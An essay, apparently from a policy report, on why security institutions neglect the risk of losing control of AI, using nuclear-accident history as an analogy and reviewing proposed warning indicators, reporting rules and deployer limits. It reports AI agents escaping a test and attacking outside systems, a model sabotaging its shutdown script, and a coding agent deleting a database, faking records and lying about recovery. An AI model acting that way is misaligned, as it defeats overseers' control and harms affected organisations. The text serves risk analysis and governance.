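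Some hawks have also written about runaway AI. In August 2026 The National Interest published *When It Comes to AI, Why Is ‘Out of Control’ the Goal?* by Leah Siskind, an AI researcher at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank. She favoured stronger federal oversight and objected that AI companies describe escapes as things that happen to them. In OpenAI's case, she wrote, people had turned down the model's safety limits, designed the test environment and given the agents a tool that could reach the internet. This is one researcher's opinion, not necessarily the think tank's, but it shows that someone who studies how adversaries use AI can publicly call for more control of American companies.

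Siskind's approach would also make a disaster easier to trace, because she treats each step towards it as somebody's decision. In the worked example, raising the chance of tracing a disaster from 30 to 90 per cent triples the official's expected penalty for speed, to 0.045. That is still well below the official's expected penalty for caution, 0.16, so better investigations alone would not change the official's choice.

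### Why threat inflation has passed over this threat

Threat inflation means presenting a danger as greater than a disinterested observer would judge it. Security institutions have often had a reason to do this, because bigger threats justify bigger budgets. One might therefore expect them to exaggerate the danger of losing control of AI.

The missile gap suggests why national security institutions have not exaggerated the risk of losing control of AI. The Air Force could expect more missiles if people believed in the gap, but a service that exaggerated loss of control could expect more tests, slower deliveries and outside supervision of its own programmes. It would also be arguing against systems it had asked Congress to buy.

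Companies have similar interests. Rendall and colleagues write that much of the lobbying about an AI race with China comes from the technology industry. They compare it to earlier cases in which groups with privileged information exaggerated foreign threats because they stood to gain from competition. They doubt that China is racing to build superintelligence, though they accept that some people who claim it is are sincere. They are not neutral judges, since they argue that racing endangers everyone. China's public conduct may also be a poor guide to its secret programmes.

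An official who exaggerates China's strength is also less likely to look foolish. Rendall et al. expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no experience of it. They see one advantage in this, since a government that does not believe in superintelligence is less likely to start a war to stop a rival from building it.

The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI publicise the danger of losing control of AI, and Siskind compares AI executives to Chicken Little. If she is right, AI companies are already inflating this threat, but no security agency has yet benefited from it.

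Officials might also favour speed because they sincerely fear defeat more than disaster. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Rendall and colleagues quote, recalls the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and warns that similar reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control. In the worked example, an official who thinks falling behind would do more than 25 units of harm, rather than 10, should choose speed for the country's sake. An observer could not tell from her choice whether she was protecting the country or her career.

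Confidential answers help to separate the two motives. Hardly any respondents to the Institute for Security and Technology's survey wanted an all-out race, which is evidence against the idea that people in the profession privately fear defeat above everything else. But the officials who set the Pentagon's priorities may be more hawkish than the respondents.

The incentives could change quickly if an agency got staff and a budget for containing AI systems, because it would then benefit from making the danger sound large. Officials who want to extend the Super Intelligence Force beyond February 2027 already have some reason to emphasise the dangers it is meant to deal with, which could include runaway agents.

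## Nuclear weapons accidents and accidental war

Armed forces have long had staff and budgets to contain the danger from their own nuclear weapons. A weapon could explode by accident, or a false warning could lead a government to fire missiles at a rival that has not attacked. No adversary intends either disaster, and the institution that owns the weapons also has to keep them safe. Of the hazards that security institutions have taken up, this is the most similar to an AI system that a defence ministry deploys and then cannot stop. Most of the public evidence is again American.

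### Always and never

A nuclear weapon must always work when the president orders it and never otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma, because a part that prevents an accident can also prevent an authorised launch. Suppose that a weapon arms only when all of its n switches close, and that each switch wrongly stays open one time in a thousand and wrongly closes one time in a thousand. If the switches fail independently, then

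chance of a dud = 1 − 0.999ⁿ

chance of accidental arming = 0.001ⁿ

In an invented example, adding a second switch to a weapon raises the chance of a dud from 0.1 to about 0.2 per cent but cuts the chance of accidental arming from one in a thousand to one in a million, so the extra safety is well worth the small loss of reliability. Officers worried more that a safer weapon could be heavier and that a crew might lose minutes waiting for a code.

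Early American bombs avoided much of the risk from accidents because crews kept the nuclear core in a separate container and inserted it during flight. In the late 1950s the United States began to deploy "sealed-pit" weapons, with the core permanently inside a shell of conventional explosive. These could be used immediately and could fit on missiles, but a crash that set off the explosive could scatter plutonium or, at worst, cause a nuclear explosion.

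In 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of an accidental detonation negligible, and a briefing officer told President Eisenhower that it "approaches zero". Engineers at Sandia, the government laboratory that makes the bombs' electrical and safety systems, were less confident. *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (National Security Archive, 2014) quotes their 1959 study, which described safety for weapons on high alert as "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages". The engineers also appealed to officers' self-interest, warning that after an accident the public and foreign governments might force the United States to reduce its readiness, or someone might mistake the explosion for the start of a war.

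AI agents pose a similar dilemma. A commander wants an agent that completes every authorised task and does nothing else, but each approval that keeps it within its limits also slows it down. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy measures how quickly staff deploy AI and how much they use it, but not whether it stays within its limits.

### Goldsboro and Thule

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell out, each more than 250 times as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. The break-up pulled out one bomb's safety pins, as if the crew had dropped it on purpose. The bomb then went through its normal arming sequence and its parachute opened. The crew had left its arm/safe switch on "safe", which kept it from exploding. In 1969 Parker Jones, a safety supervisor at Sandia, concluded that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage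 switch" had prevented a catastrophe (Connecticut Public, 2013). The same kind of switch had failed in other incidents.

The second bomb's parachute did not open, and its high-voltage battery never started. The impact with the ground turned its switch to "armed" but also broke the contacts. The bomb was not close to exploding, but it showed that a crash could move the type of switch that the first bomb's safety had depended on.

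On 21 January 1968, a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed on the sea ice near Thule, an American air base in Greenland. Fire destroyed the bombs and scattered radioactive debris. Strategic Air Command, which ran the bomber force, kept a B-52 over Thule at all hours to watch the base's missile-warning radar. If headquarters lost contact with the radar, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it. But if one of the bombs had exploded near the base, headquarters could have lost contact with both the radar and the bomber, and might have concluded that the Soviet Union had attacked.

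The Thule accident also caused trouble with Denmark, an ally that governed Greenland and publicly refused to have nuclear weapons on its territory. Two years earlier, another B-52 had collided with a tanker aircraft over the Spanish village of Palomares. The accident contaminated farmland, and a hydrogen bomb was missing in the Mediterranean for almost three months. Air Force press officers had to call it "the thing that is not a bomb" when they told reporters about the search, because American policy was to neither confirm nor deny the presence of nuclear weapons abroad.

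According to *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, an introduction by Sandia engineer Wolfgang (2012), the Air Force stopped flying nuclear-armed bombers on permanent airborne alert the day after the Thule crash. By then the United States had hundreds of missiles in silos and on submarines, so it gave up little by ending these flights.

### One in a million

Within three months of the Thule crash, the Pentagon had set numerical limits on the risk of a premature nuclear detonation. In ordinary storage and handling, the chance was not to exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime. In a fire, crash or other abnormal event, it was not to exceed one in a million per accident. *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (House Armed Services Committee, 1990) reproduces the two letters that set out these limits, which Carl Walske, chair of the committee linking the Pentagon to the Atomic Energy Commission,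 sent to the commission.

Walske's other letter concerned one-point safety. A warhead's explosive shell has to go off at many points at once to squeeze the core evenly, but a bullet or a fall would probably set it off at only one. Walske required that, if this happened, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT (about 2 kilograms) be at most one in a million. Some American designs carried a real risk of a nuclear yield from a single point, according to Nuclear Secrecy Blog's *final switch goldsboro 1961* (2013).

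The accident record is too short to show whether the weapons met these limits. Wolfgang counts 32 American nuclear weapon accidents, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. By the method used earlier for ten quiet years, the highest chance of an explosion per accident that fits this record at 95 per cent confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/32) ≈ 0.09

The record therefore fits Walske's one in a million, but also a probability of almost one in ten. Even the higher figure assumes that every accident could have caused a nuclear explosion, but some of the bombs had no core.

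Testing also cannot show in practice that a device fails less than once in a million times. At the same confidence, that would take about three million tests without a failure, and Wolfgang notes that this is far more parts than the weapons programme would ever build. Sandia's solution, which it called enhanced nuclear detonation safety, was to use two independent devices that each fail no more than once in a thousand times. About 3,000 tests without a failure can demonstrate that for each device, and because the devices are independent, the chance that both fail is at most one in a million.

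The design seals the firing circuits inside a barrier that keeps out stray electricity. Power can get in only through two "strong links", switches built to stay open in a fire or crash. One closes when it receives a coded signal from an operator, and the other when it senses the motion of a real flight. The signals are unlike anything a lightning strike or a damaged cable would produce. A "weak link", such as a capacitor the weapon needs to fire, is built to fail at a lower temperature than the strong links, so a fire disables the weapon before the strong links fail.

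Sandia's engineers chose this approach partly because they could not list every possible accident. In December 1964, on an icy taxiway in Indiana, a bomber's five bombs had been exposed to extreme cold and then to burning fuel, a combination the designers had not foreseen.

The calculation fails if one cause can defeat both switches. If there is a one in 10,000 chance that some flaw makes both fail together, the total risk is about one in 10,000, which is 100 times the limit, however good each switch is on its own. This is a serious problem for applying the same method to AI. Unlike a fire, a misaligned agent that has disabled its monitor might deliberately try to disable the shutdown control next, possibly by the same trick. Testing software is millions of times cheaper than burning bombs was for Sandia. But a model may behave differently when it is being tested, and nobody knows what conditions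 would make it fail as well as engineers know the melting point of a capacitor.

### Locks, burned boards and the Drell panel

A bomb that won't go off by accident can still be dangerous if the wrong person gets hold of it. In late 1960 members of Congress toured NATO bases in Europe, where American bombs sat on allied aircraft with little more than a sentry to prevent their use. Sandia was working on an electronic lock, later known as a permissive action link, that would keep a weapon from arming without a code. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe. The locks were easier to accept than withdrawing the weapons because they let the United States leave the weapons with allies and still control their use.

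The armed forces adopted the locks unevenly. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the Air Force had for years set the unlocking code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros, which the Air Force has denied. Submarines went without such locks for longer. In 1990 a submarine crew needed an outside order to launch its missiles but could physically launch them without an outside code.

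Sandia's campaign for safer warheads met more resistance. William Stevens, a Sandia safety official, later wrote a history of the campaign, which the National Security Archive (2022) obtained and published. He recalls that when engineers described some devices as "goofproofers", Air Force officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel. In 1974 a Sandia vice president, Glenn Fowler, wrote that seven kinds of air-delivered weapon had safety problems and needed to be modified or retired. His staff brought the Pentagon a display board of weapon parts damaged by fire and crushing. According to Stevens, defence officials took the "Burned-Board Briefing" as an attack on their management and responded with angry comments that "defied reason".

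Senior officials reasoned that they could order more studies and wait for better weapons to replace the old ones, since no weapon had exploded by accident. The Pentagon accepted Sandia's recommendations in principle in 1979, but the government did not begin modifying existing weapons until 1984, 12 years after Sandia developed the remedy. This looks like discounting in priority and provision, because the Pentagon had a written standard, knew that some weapons did not meet it and still spent its money on new weapons first.

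The worst case was a short-range missile that bombers carried waiting on alert. Experts had warned since 1974 that a fire during an engine-start drill might scatter its plutonium or cause a nuclear explosion. Officials evaded questions about the danger until Senator John Glenn took an interest, the directors of the weapons laboratories testified to Congress and The Washington Post published the story. In June 1990 the defence secretary, Dick Cheney, took the missile off the alert bombers.

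That year the House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists, Sidney Drell, Charles Townes and John Foster, to review the whole stockpile. They found that only 52 per cent of American weapons had the modern electrical safety system and 25 per cent had an explosive that was unlikely to go off in a crash. New three-dimensional computer models had also shown that, for some warheads, the risk of an unintended nuclear detonation was greater than experts had believed.

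In their account, making the Trident II submarine missile safer would have reduced its performance. The safer explosive has about two-thirds as much energy per pound as conventional high explosive, so a warhead needs more of it. To use it in 1983, officials would have had to accept slightly less powerful warheads, perhaps 10 per cent less range, or seven warheads per missile instead of eight. They chose the more dangerous conventional explosive, partly because they thought an accident at the Navy's isolated bases was unlikely to harm the public. The Navy kept the warhead after the panel's criticism, and it still contained conventional high explosive after its latest refurbishment.

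The panel wanted designers to prove that a weapon was safe, rather than point to a lack of evidence that it was dangerous. It proposed permanent "red teams" to look for faults. These teams would include no one who had helped design the weapon and would have direct access to the secretaries of defence and energy. The panel also objected that a one-star admiral chaired the main safety committee and had to challenge officers senior to him, which it described as career-threatening.

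### Warnings of attacks that were not happening

On 9 November 1979 computers at NORAD, the American and Canadian air defence command, showed a large Soviet missile attack. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president on board. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, it took six minutes to check satellite data and find no sign of the missiles. Technicians had been testing a NORAD computer with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation had somehow reached the live display.

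The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that NORAD had asked for a separate computer for such tests before the 1979 incident but had not received the money. It got one after the alarms of 1980. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents also got out of a test that was supposed to be isolated. The 1979 test released only false information, which operators could check against other instruments, whereas OpenAI's agents took actions of their own in other people's systems.

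The next false alarm, on 28 May 1980, was minor, but more serious ones followed on 3 and 6 June. A NORAD computer regularly sent out messages that "000" missiles had been launched. It began replacing some of the zeros with twos, so the messages reported first two and then 200 submarine missiles. Bomber crews started their engines. Warning sensors showed nothing unusual, and commanders called off the alert. The Pentagon blamed a 46-cent computer chip, but the defence secretary, Harold Brown, wrote to President Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the chip fail again, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

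During one of these alarms, the military assistant William Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, to say that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. A second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was about to telephone Carter when Odom called again to say that other warning systems had detected no launches. The archive's 2012 account dates the calls to November 1979, but Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates them to 3 June 1980. The later date may be right, since Odom described monitoring a conference call that night as "eerie".

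The best-known Soviet false alarm came on 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. A new satellite system indicated that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, doubted that the United States would start a war with five missiles, and ground radar did not confirm the launches. He reported a malfunction. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the false alarm. If Petrov had passed on the warning as genuine, his superiors might also have concluded that it was false, but they would have had only minutes to decide.

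In each false alarm, someone had an independent source of information and enough time to use it. Brown expected more false alarms and relied on "human safeguards" to stop anyone from doing something irreversible. But Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, wrote in 1979 that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

### Sagan and the limits of safety

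Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, examined these incidents in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) to test two theories of how organisations handle dangerous technology. One of them, high reliability theory, draws on studies by Todd La Porte and his colleagues at Berkeley of aircraft carriers, air traffic control and power systems, which seemed to have remarkably few serious failures. The theory attributes this success to backup systems, intensive training, a habit of learning from mistakes and leaders who put safety first.

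The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he argued that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems that are both complex, so that their parts interact in unexpected ways, and tightly coupled, so that a failure spreads before anyone can intervene. Backups can increase the risk by adding more parts. The bomber over Thule was a backup for the radar, but it brought hydrogen bombs close to the station, and losing contact with the station would have looked like an attack.

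Sagan expected the nuclear forces to be a favourable case for high reliability theory, because they had money, discipline and strong reasons to avoid an accident. But he found many near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin the wrong alarm rang, and pilots ran to fighters carrying nuclear weapons, believing that war had begun. An officer stopped the planes on the runway.

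He also found that organisations learned less from such incidents than they could have. Officers had careers and budgets to protect, secrecy kept one command from hearing about another's mistakes, and officials preferred to blame a chip or a technician rather than the design of the system. He noted that the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have been more dangerous if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis.

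La Porte and his colleague Gene Rochlin objected that Sagan and Perrow had turned their work into a rival theory. La Porte and Rochlin had described how some organisations achieve unusual reliability, but had not claimed that others could easily copy them or that accidents would never happen. Other critics think normal accident theory is too hard to disprove, because its supporters can attribute any long period of safety to luck. The optimists' main evidence is that the nuclear forces had no accidental nuclear explosion and no accidental war. But the earlier calculation could not rule out a nearly one in ten chance of a nuclear explosion per accident, so it is hard to know how much credit the organisations deserve.

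The July attack by OpenAI's agents fits Perrow's description because the agents worked together in ways nobody had planned and the company noticed too late to stop them. A developer might add a second AI system to monitor the first, but if both had similar training, both might miss the same danger.

### How rivals came to share the hazard

The United States and the Soviet Union began to treat accidental war as a danger they shared while they were still aiming missiles at each other. During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between their leaders took hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, which at first was a teleprinter link.

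In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on nuclear accidents. Each promised to maintain its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use, to notify the other immediately of any unexplained nuclear incident that could lead to war, and to give advance notice of certain missile tests. In 1987 they agreed to open nuclear risk reduction centres in Washington and Moscow to exchange such notices routinely, an idea that Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner had promoted.

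These agreements required little of either government. Neither had to give up a weapon, admit inspectors or trust the other's intentions, and each benefited if its rival did not mistake an accident for an attack.

The agreements did not guarantee candour. After the alarm of November 1979, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the incident was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was reacting to American press reports that top American leaders had not known about the alarm. The Pentagon wrote the first draft of Washington's reply, which called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable". American diplomats were also worried about their NATO allies, who were debating whether to accept new American nuclear missiles in Europe, and briefed them on the alarm before replying to Moscow.

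The AI incident channel that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on in September 2026 resembles the 1971 agreement, and it likewise requires little of either government. But a government may not know that a company's AI agent has escaped, whereas it would know if one of its bombers had crashed. A warning would also reveal something about the sender's AI systems. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, describes Jeffrey Ding's study of how the United States shared nuclear safety technology with Russia and China. Ding found that rivals can share simple ideas fairly easily, but that sharing complex technology takes close technical cooperation and trust, because each side risks exposing secrets. If he is right, Washington and Beijing could agree on when to call each other long before they could help each other contain an escaped agent.

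### What moved the institutions, and whether it would work for AI

Nuclear near misses that left physical wreckage were hard to ignore, whereas an AI near miss usually leaves nothing more visible than a company's logs. Two hydrogen bombs fell in North Carolina, and workers spent four months removing contaminated ice from Greenland after the Thule crash. Within months, that crash led to a change in operations and a numerical standard. The July attack also prompted action, including the early-warning system that the US government is building, but it did not lead to a comparable standard.

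Sandia's engineers worked for the government's weapons programme, knew the designs and had seen how fire affected the weapons. CAISI has some of the same skills but relies on private developers for access to their models. Even Sandia's in-house expertise was not enough. Sandia had evidence of the danger in 1974, but the short-range missile stayed on alert bombers until Congress and the press intervened 16 years later.

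The accidents at Palomares and Thule embarrassed the United States abroad and threatened the Air Force's access to foreign bases it needed, so officers could support safety measures to protect their own mission. No publicly known AI incident has caused a similar quarrel with an ally, but one easily could. An AI agent that escapes from an American laboratory might break into the computer systems of a European hospital or ministry.

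The armed forces accepted fixes most readily when the fixes left their arsenal intact. They accepted locks and safer switches, but not the explosive that would have reduced Trident's range or the number of warheads it carried. If defence ministries treat AI the same way, they will accept shutdown controls and isolated test computers sooner than limits on how much agents may do on their own. Some safety measures may also encourage risk-taking. Hatz cites a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues in which investment in safety can lead competitors to deploy immature systems faster, because they feel protected.

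Hatz agrees with critics that AI and nuclear weapons differ greatly. AI is a general-purpose technology, companies develop most of it, software is hard to inspect and improves quickly, and governments have no shared experience like Hiroshima to settle arguments about the danger. She argues that the comparison is still useful because we can learn from seeing why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. Nuclear safety also had the advantage that a bomb in storage does nothing until something acts on it, whereas an AI agent has to act to be useful.

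The risks of nuclear accidents and of losing control of AI overlap where AI could help to run nuclear forces. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a semi-automatic system that could help a few officers in a bunker launch missiles if an attack had cut off the country's leaders. American policy has been to keep people in charge. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use. In the defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress endorsed the principle of positive human action in carrying out such decisions. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, Xi and Trump discussed AI in military decisions more broadly.

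The people on duty in 1979 and 1983 needed evidence that did not come from the faulty system, so a rule that a human must decide would not have been enough. If AI software combined satellite and radar data into a single assessment, an officer in Petrov's position might still have the authority to call it a false alarm but have no separate evidence to check the assessment against. The promise to keep a human involved in "informing" the president could address this danger only if that person can see the original data and has time to check it.

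## Proposals to give loss of control an owner, warning signs and a response plan

In 1979 the officers at NORAD knew which signs would mean a missile attack, which instruments to check and whom to call. Officials have not agreed on similar signs, checks and contacts for an AI system that is escaping its operators' control. Researchers have proposed warning signs, reporting rules, emergency plans and limits on what AI agents may do, but they have said less about which part of government should be in charge.

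### Warning signs

The Institute for Security and Technology wants governments and companies to watch for loss of control using indications and warning, a method of listing the signs of a threat and monitoring them. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, who set out the proposal in February 2026, trace the method to Cold War efforts to anticipate missile launches and military build-ups. The CIA's Counterterrorist Center failed to apply it to attacks with aircraft before September 2001.

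An indicator is a sign to watch for, and an indication is evidence that the sign has appeared. The US military defines both in terms of an enemy's intentions. The institute's indicators cover seven kinds of behaviour by AI systems, with no enemy involved.

| Indicator | What the AI system does | Examples of what observers might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Pursues a hidden goal while appearing to follow its developers' aims | Gaps in its recorded reasoning, invented explanations |
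| Manipulation | Exploits vulnerable users, operators or other AI systems | Behaviour that changes with how easily a user is influenced |
| Deception | Creates false beliefs by misstatement or omission | Different answers in tests and in real use |
| Self-preservation | Avoids shutdown, correction or replacement | Concealed errors, a return to old behaviour after a safety update |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Seeks tools, data or access beyond its limits | Unexpected network connections or requests for permission |
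| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursues the wrong goal in new conditions | Poor results in use despite success in training |
| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually becomes less aligned while in service | Changes to the model that nobody logged |

The institute found published evidence of all seven, much of it from laboratory tests. In one experiment by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. Models did this less often when given clearer instructions, but some still did.

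A scale of warning levels runs from 0, when nobody has seen any of these behaviours, to 5, when control has broken down and harm is spreading. At Level 1 the behaviours appear only in research. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in ordinary use, or several studies that point to the same behaviour. Level 3 covers similar incidents in different places, or two behaviours in the same system. The criteria for Level 4 include widespread incidents, three or more behaviours in one case, deliberate concealment and measurable harm.

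Suppose an air force uses an AI agent to order spare parts, and the agent connects to an outside server it does not need for the job. Staff check whether somebody changed its settings or a hacker broke in. If neither explains the connection, they record an indication of unauthorised resource acquisition, which on its own is a Level 2 event. Two other bases then report the same thing, and the level rises to 3. Someone now has to decide whether to suspend the agent at every base, which would delay aircraft repairs.

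Tkeshelashvili and her co-authors write that indications can trigger specific responses, but they attach no response to any level in the institute's scheme and name no government office to watch the indicators or declare a level. They expect companies, researchers and policymakers to share the work, and the institute itself plans to keep monitoring the risk.

The levels are also ambiguous. When a Replit coding agent deleted a company's database, it created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide the loss and falsely said that recovery was impossible. The institute counts three indicators in this case, along with concealment and real harm, which could make it Level 4. But it also calls the case isolated and quickly contained, which suggests Level 2. A duty officer could hardly act on a scale that allows both readings of the same incident.

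Indicators would help most with the lack of precedent, because officials could learn from small incidents before a large one happens. They would also give intelligence analysts something to collect on a hazard that has no adversary behind it. But AI companies would still hold most of the logs, and CNAS (2026) warned in July that the companies may lack the monitoring to notice dangerous behaviour.

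### Reporting and escalation

Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed advice on emergencies in the RAND Europe report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*. They found no consensus on which warning signs matter and no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Detection depends mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking.

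They want governments and developers to agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, and they want governments to track computing resources. Developers should write procedures for escalating a warning and rehearse them. Governments should consider mandatory reporting and give employees of AI companies a protected way to disclose dangers. Developers should also prepare fast, flexible containment measures, since a response may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

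Mandatory reporting and whistleblower protection would make officials less dependent on what companies choose to tell them, but would do little for a defence ministry official who expects to suffer for delaying a project. RAND Europe also leaves much of the containment to developers, who may be unable to stop the system. Gruetzemacher (2026) deals more directly with cases where developers can't stop it, and combines a government response with work to make infrastructure and institutions more resilient.

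*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes requiring developers to write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model. Any event that weakened a claim in the case would count as an incident. The developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it, and the agency could coordinate emergency containment.

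This rule would have helped little in July. OpenAI took so long to trace the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents that its reporting deadline would have fallen eight days after the attack ended. The agents also escaped from an internal test, and a developer that needs a case only before public release might not have written one by then. A reporting rule would have to cover internal use and require companies to look for incidents and report the ones they find.

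### Limits set by the deployer

Stix and colleagues wrote Apollo Research's playbook for organisations that use AI systems, including defence ministries. They think researchers know too little about which capabilities or tendencies would cause a loss of control, so they concentrate on what these organisations can decide. This includes the system's deployment context (its purpose and where it operates), affordances (the resources it can use to affect the world) and permissions (what it may do with those resources).

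The air force in the earlier example would first ask whether this use of the agent is high-stakes and what else would fail if the agent failed. It would then review each of the agent's affordances. An agent that orders parts needs stock records and a way to place orders, but probably not the open internet. The air force would grant the narrowest permissions that let the agent do its job, and weigh any reduction in human oversight against the time it saves. Its staff should also expect that a more advanced agent might try to persuade them to give it more access. For the wider organisation, Stix and colleagues recommend a policy on acceptable uses and an easy-to-implement emergency plan.

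Pistillo, Faraone and Herman (2026) apply this approach to defence and intelligence agencies in *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security*. They propose using mission-specific tests to work out which affordances and permissions to address first.

A commander who considers misalignment speculative could still accept these measures, because an agent with narrow permissions also does less damage when it malfunctions or a hacker takes it over. A ministry can also set permissions without access to the developer's secrets. But the incentive to move quickly would remain, because withholding permissions may make an agent less useful, and the Pentagon's January strategy ties future funding partly to use. A ministry's rules also cannot prevent an agent from escaping a company's own test.

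### Whether security institutions should own the risk

Security institutions have money that civilian testers lack, and they have round-the-clock staff and experience of emergencies. Containment could also require orders that only senior national security officials can authorise. Security institutions can look for incidents that foreign laboratories are hiding and examine classified systems. In any case, they must take responsibility for the agents they deploy, as the armed forces do for their nuclear weapons.

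Trump took a step towards making security officials responsible for the risk when he put Jay Clayton, the intelligence chief, in charge of the Super Intelligence Force. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that Clayton wants a process for companies to report incidents and is considering making it mandatory. After Anthropic's agents submitted visa applications, he said, his team immediately told the company to help the affected organisations and stop it from happening again. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said of AI products that hack websites. An intelligence chief can evidently hold an American company to account for an accident that no foreign enemy caused.

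One of the main objections is that an agency could classify every report of an escaped AI agent, which would prevent companies and other governments from learning from it. Deudney objected to treating environmental problems as security threats because institutions built around secrecy and force are poorly suited to them, and his objection applies here too. Giving the risk an owner also may not be enough to get it addressed, since officials responsible for dangerous nuclear weapons put off fixing them for years until outsiders intervened.

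The institutions are also under pressure to race. The Pentagon would have to police the same agents it is supposed to deploy quickly under its own strategy. Just Security points out that a government could lose control of AI it uses in its own cyber operations, with stakes that could be much higher than in this summer's incidents. An agency running such an operation would have strong reasons not to publicise a failure.

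Giving the risk an owner could also lead a country to treat a shared danger as a contest with its rivals. Mint's opinion piece *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind* says Clayton's job includes planning for "SI-enabled threats", a phrase that fits an enemy using AI better than it fits an AI system acting without authority. By contrast, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* on its warning signs says the work "isn't about one country gaining advantage over another".

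*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) offers a compromise by making resilience and risk management part of a competitive national strategy. This might persuade hawkish ministers to pay for precautions, but it gives them little reason to share those precautions with China, even though a Strict loss of control there would also kill Americans.

These arguments support giving security institutions emergency powers and responsibility for their own systems, but they make a weaker case for letting those institutions judge, alone and in secret, whether the systems are safe.

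### Whether AI safety has lowered defence standards

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that the language of AI safety has weakened safety in defence. They start with Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis during the Cold War. Starr thought experts should measure a risk and democratic institutions should decide how much of it to accept, so that engineers could test a system against that threshold.

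Some established standards limit how often a safety function may fail when it is needed. The limit ranges across four levels, from one failure in ten demands to one in 10,000. A "safety case" is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets its limit for a particular use in a particular setting. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that AI companies have borrowed the term for claims with no such limit or setting, for example that a model will not "strategically undermine" safety measures. An official might approve an AI system because the term is familiar, even though nobody has shown that the system meets the older standard.

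They call this "safety revisionism" and blame it on companies and AI safety organisations that invoke an arms race and speculative existential risks. Their main Pentagon example is Task Force Lima, which was supposed to develop a way to evaluate general-purpose models for defence. It assessed what the models could do instead of using traditional safety methods. The Pentagon followed it with a unit for rapid experimentation.

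The criticism also applies to some of the proposals above. The institute's indicators don't include an acceptable failure rate, and a "national security case" could become a safety case in name only. The criticism applies less to Apollo's playbook because it begins with a particular use and setting.

One could reply that AI companies lack numbers because nobody knows how to calculate them for a model that may behave differently when it detects a test. Older methods need to account for that hazard, whatever researchers call it. This reply supports research on misalignment but does not justify deploying a system in a critical role before anyone can show it is safe enough.

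Khlaaf and Myers West are less convincing about who is to blame. The Pentagon's own January strategy puts speed ahead of alignment, and many people who worry about losing control of AI oppose a race.

### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against a race to build superintelligence by starting from its supporters' own assumptions. Supporters think superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman reply that, if so, a rival that is falling behind might attack before the project is finished. A system able to defeat every army would also be catastrophic if it escaped human control. Such an advantage would probably require very rapid progress, which would leave little time to develop controls. Even a controlled system would give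 a few people enough power to threaten democracy at home, especially if a secretive security agency ran the project.

They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does, but to race if the other races. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let q be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is then better when

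10q > 2q + (1 − q), which means q > 1/9

A state should therefore hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11 per cent chance that its rival will hold back too. But this threshold depends heavily on the invented payoffs. If racing alone were worth 9, the threshold would rise to 50 per cent. If it were worth more than 10, each state would race whatever the other did, which is a prisoner's dilemma. A government that discounts loss of control will overestimate the value of winning, and may mistake a trust dilemma for a prisoner's dilemma.

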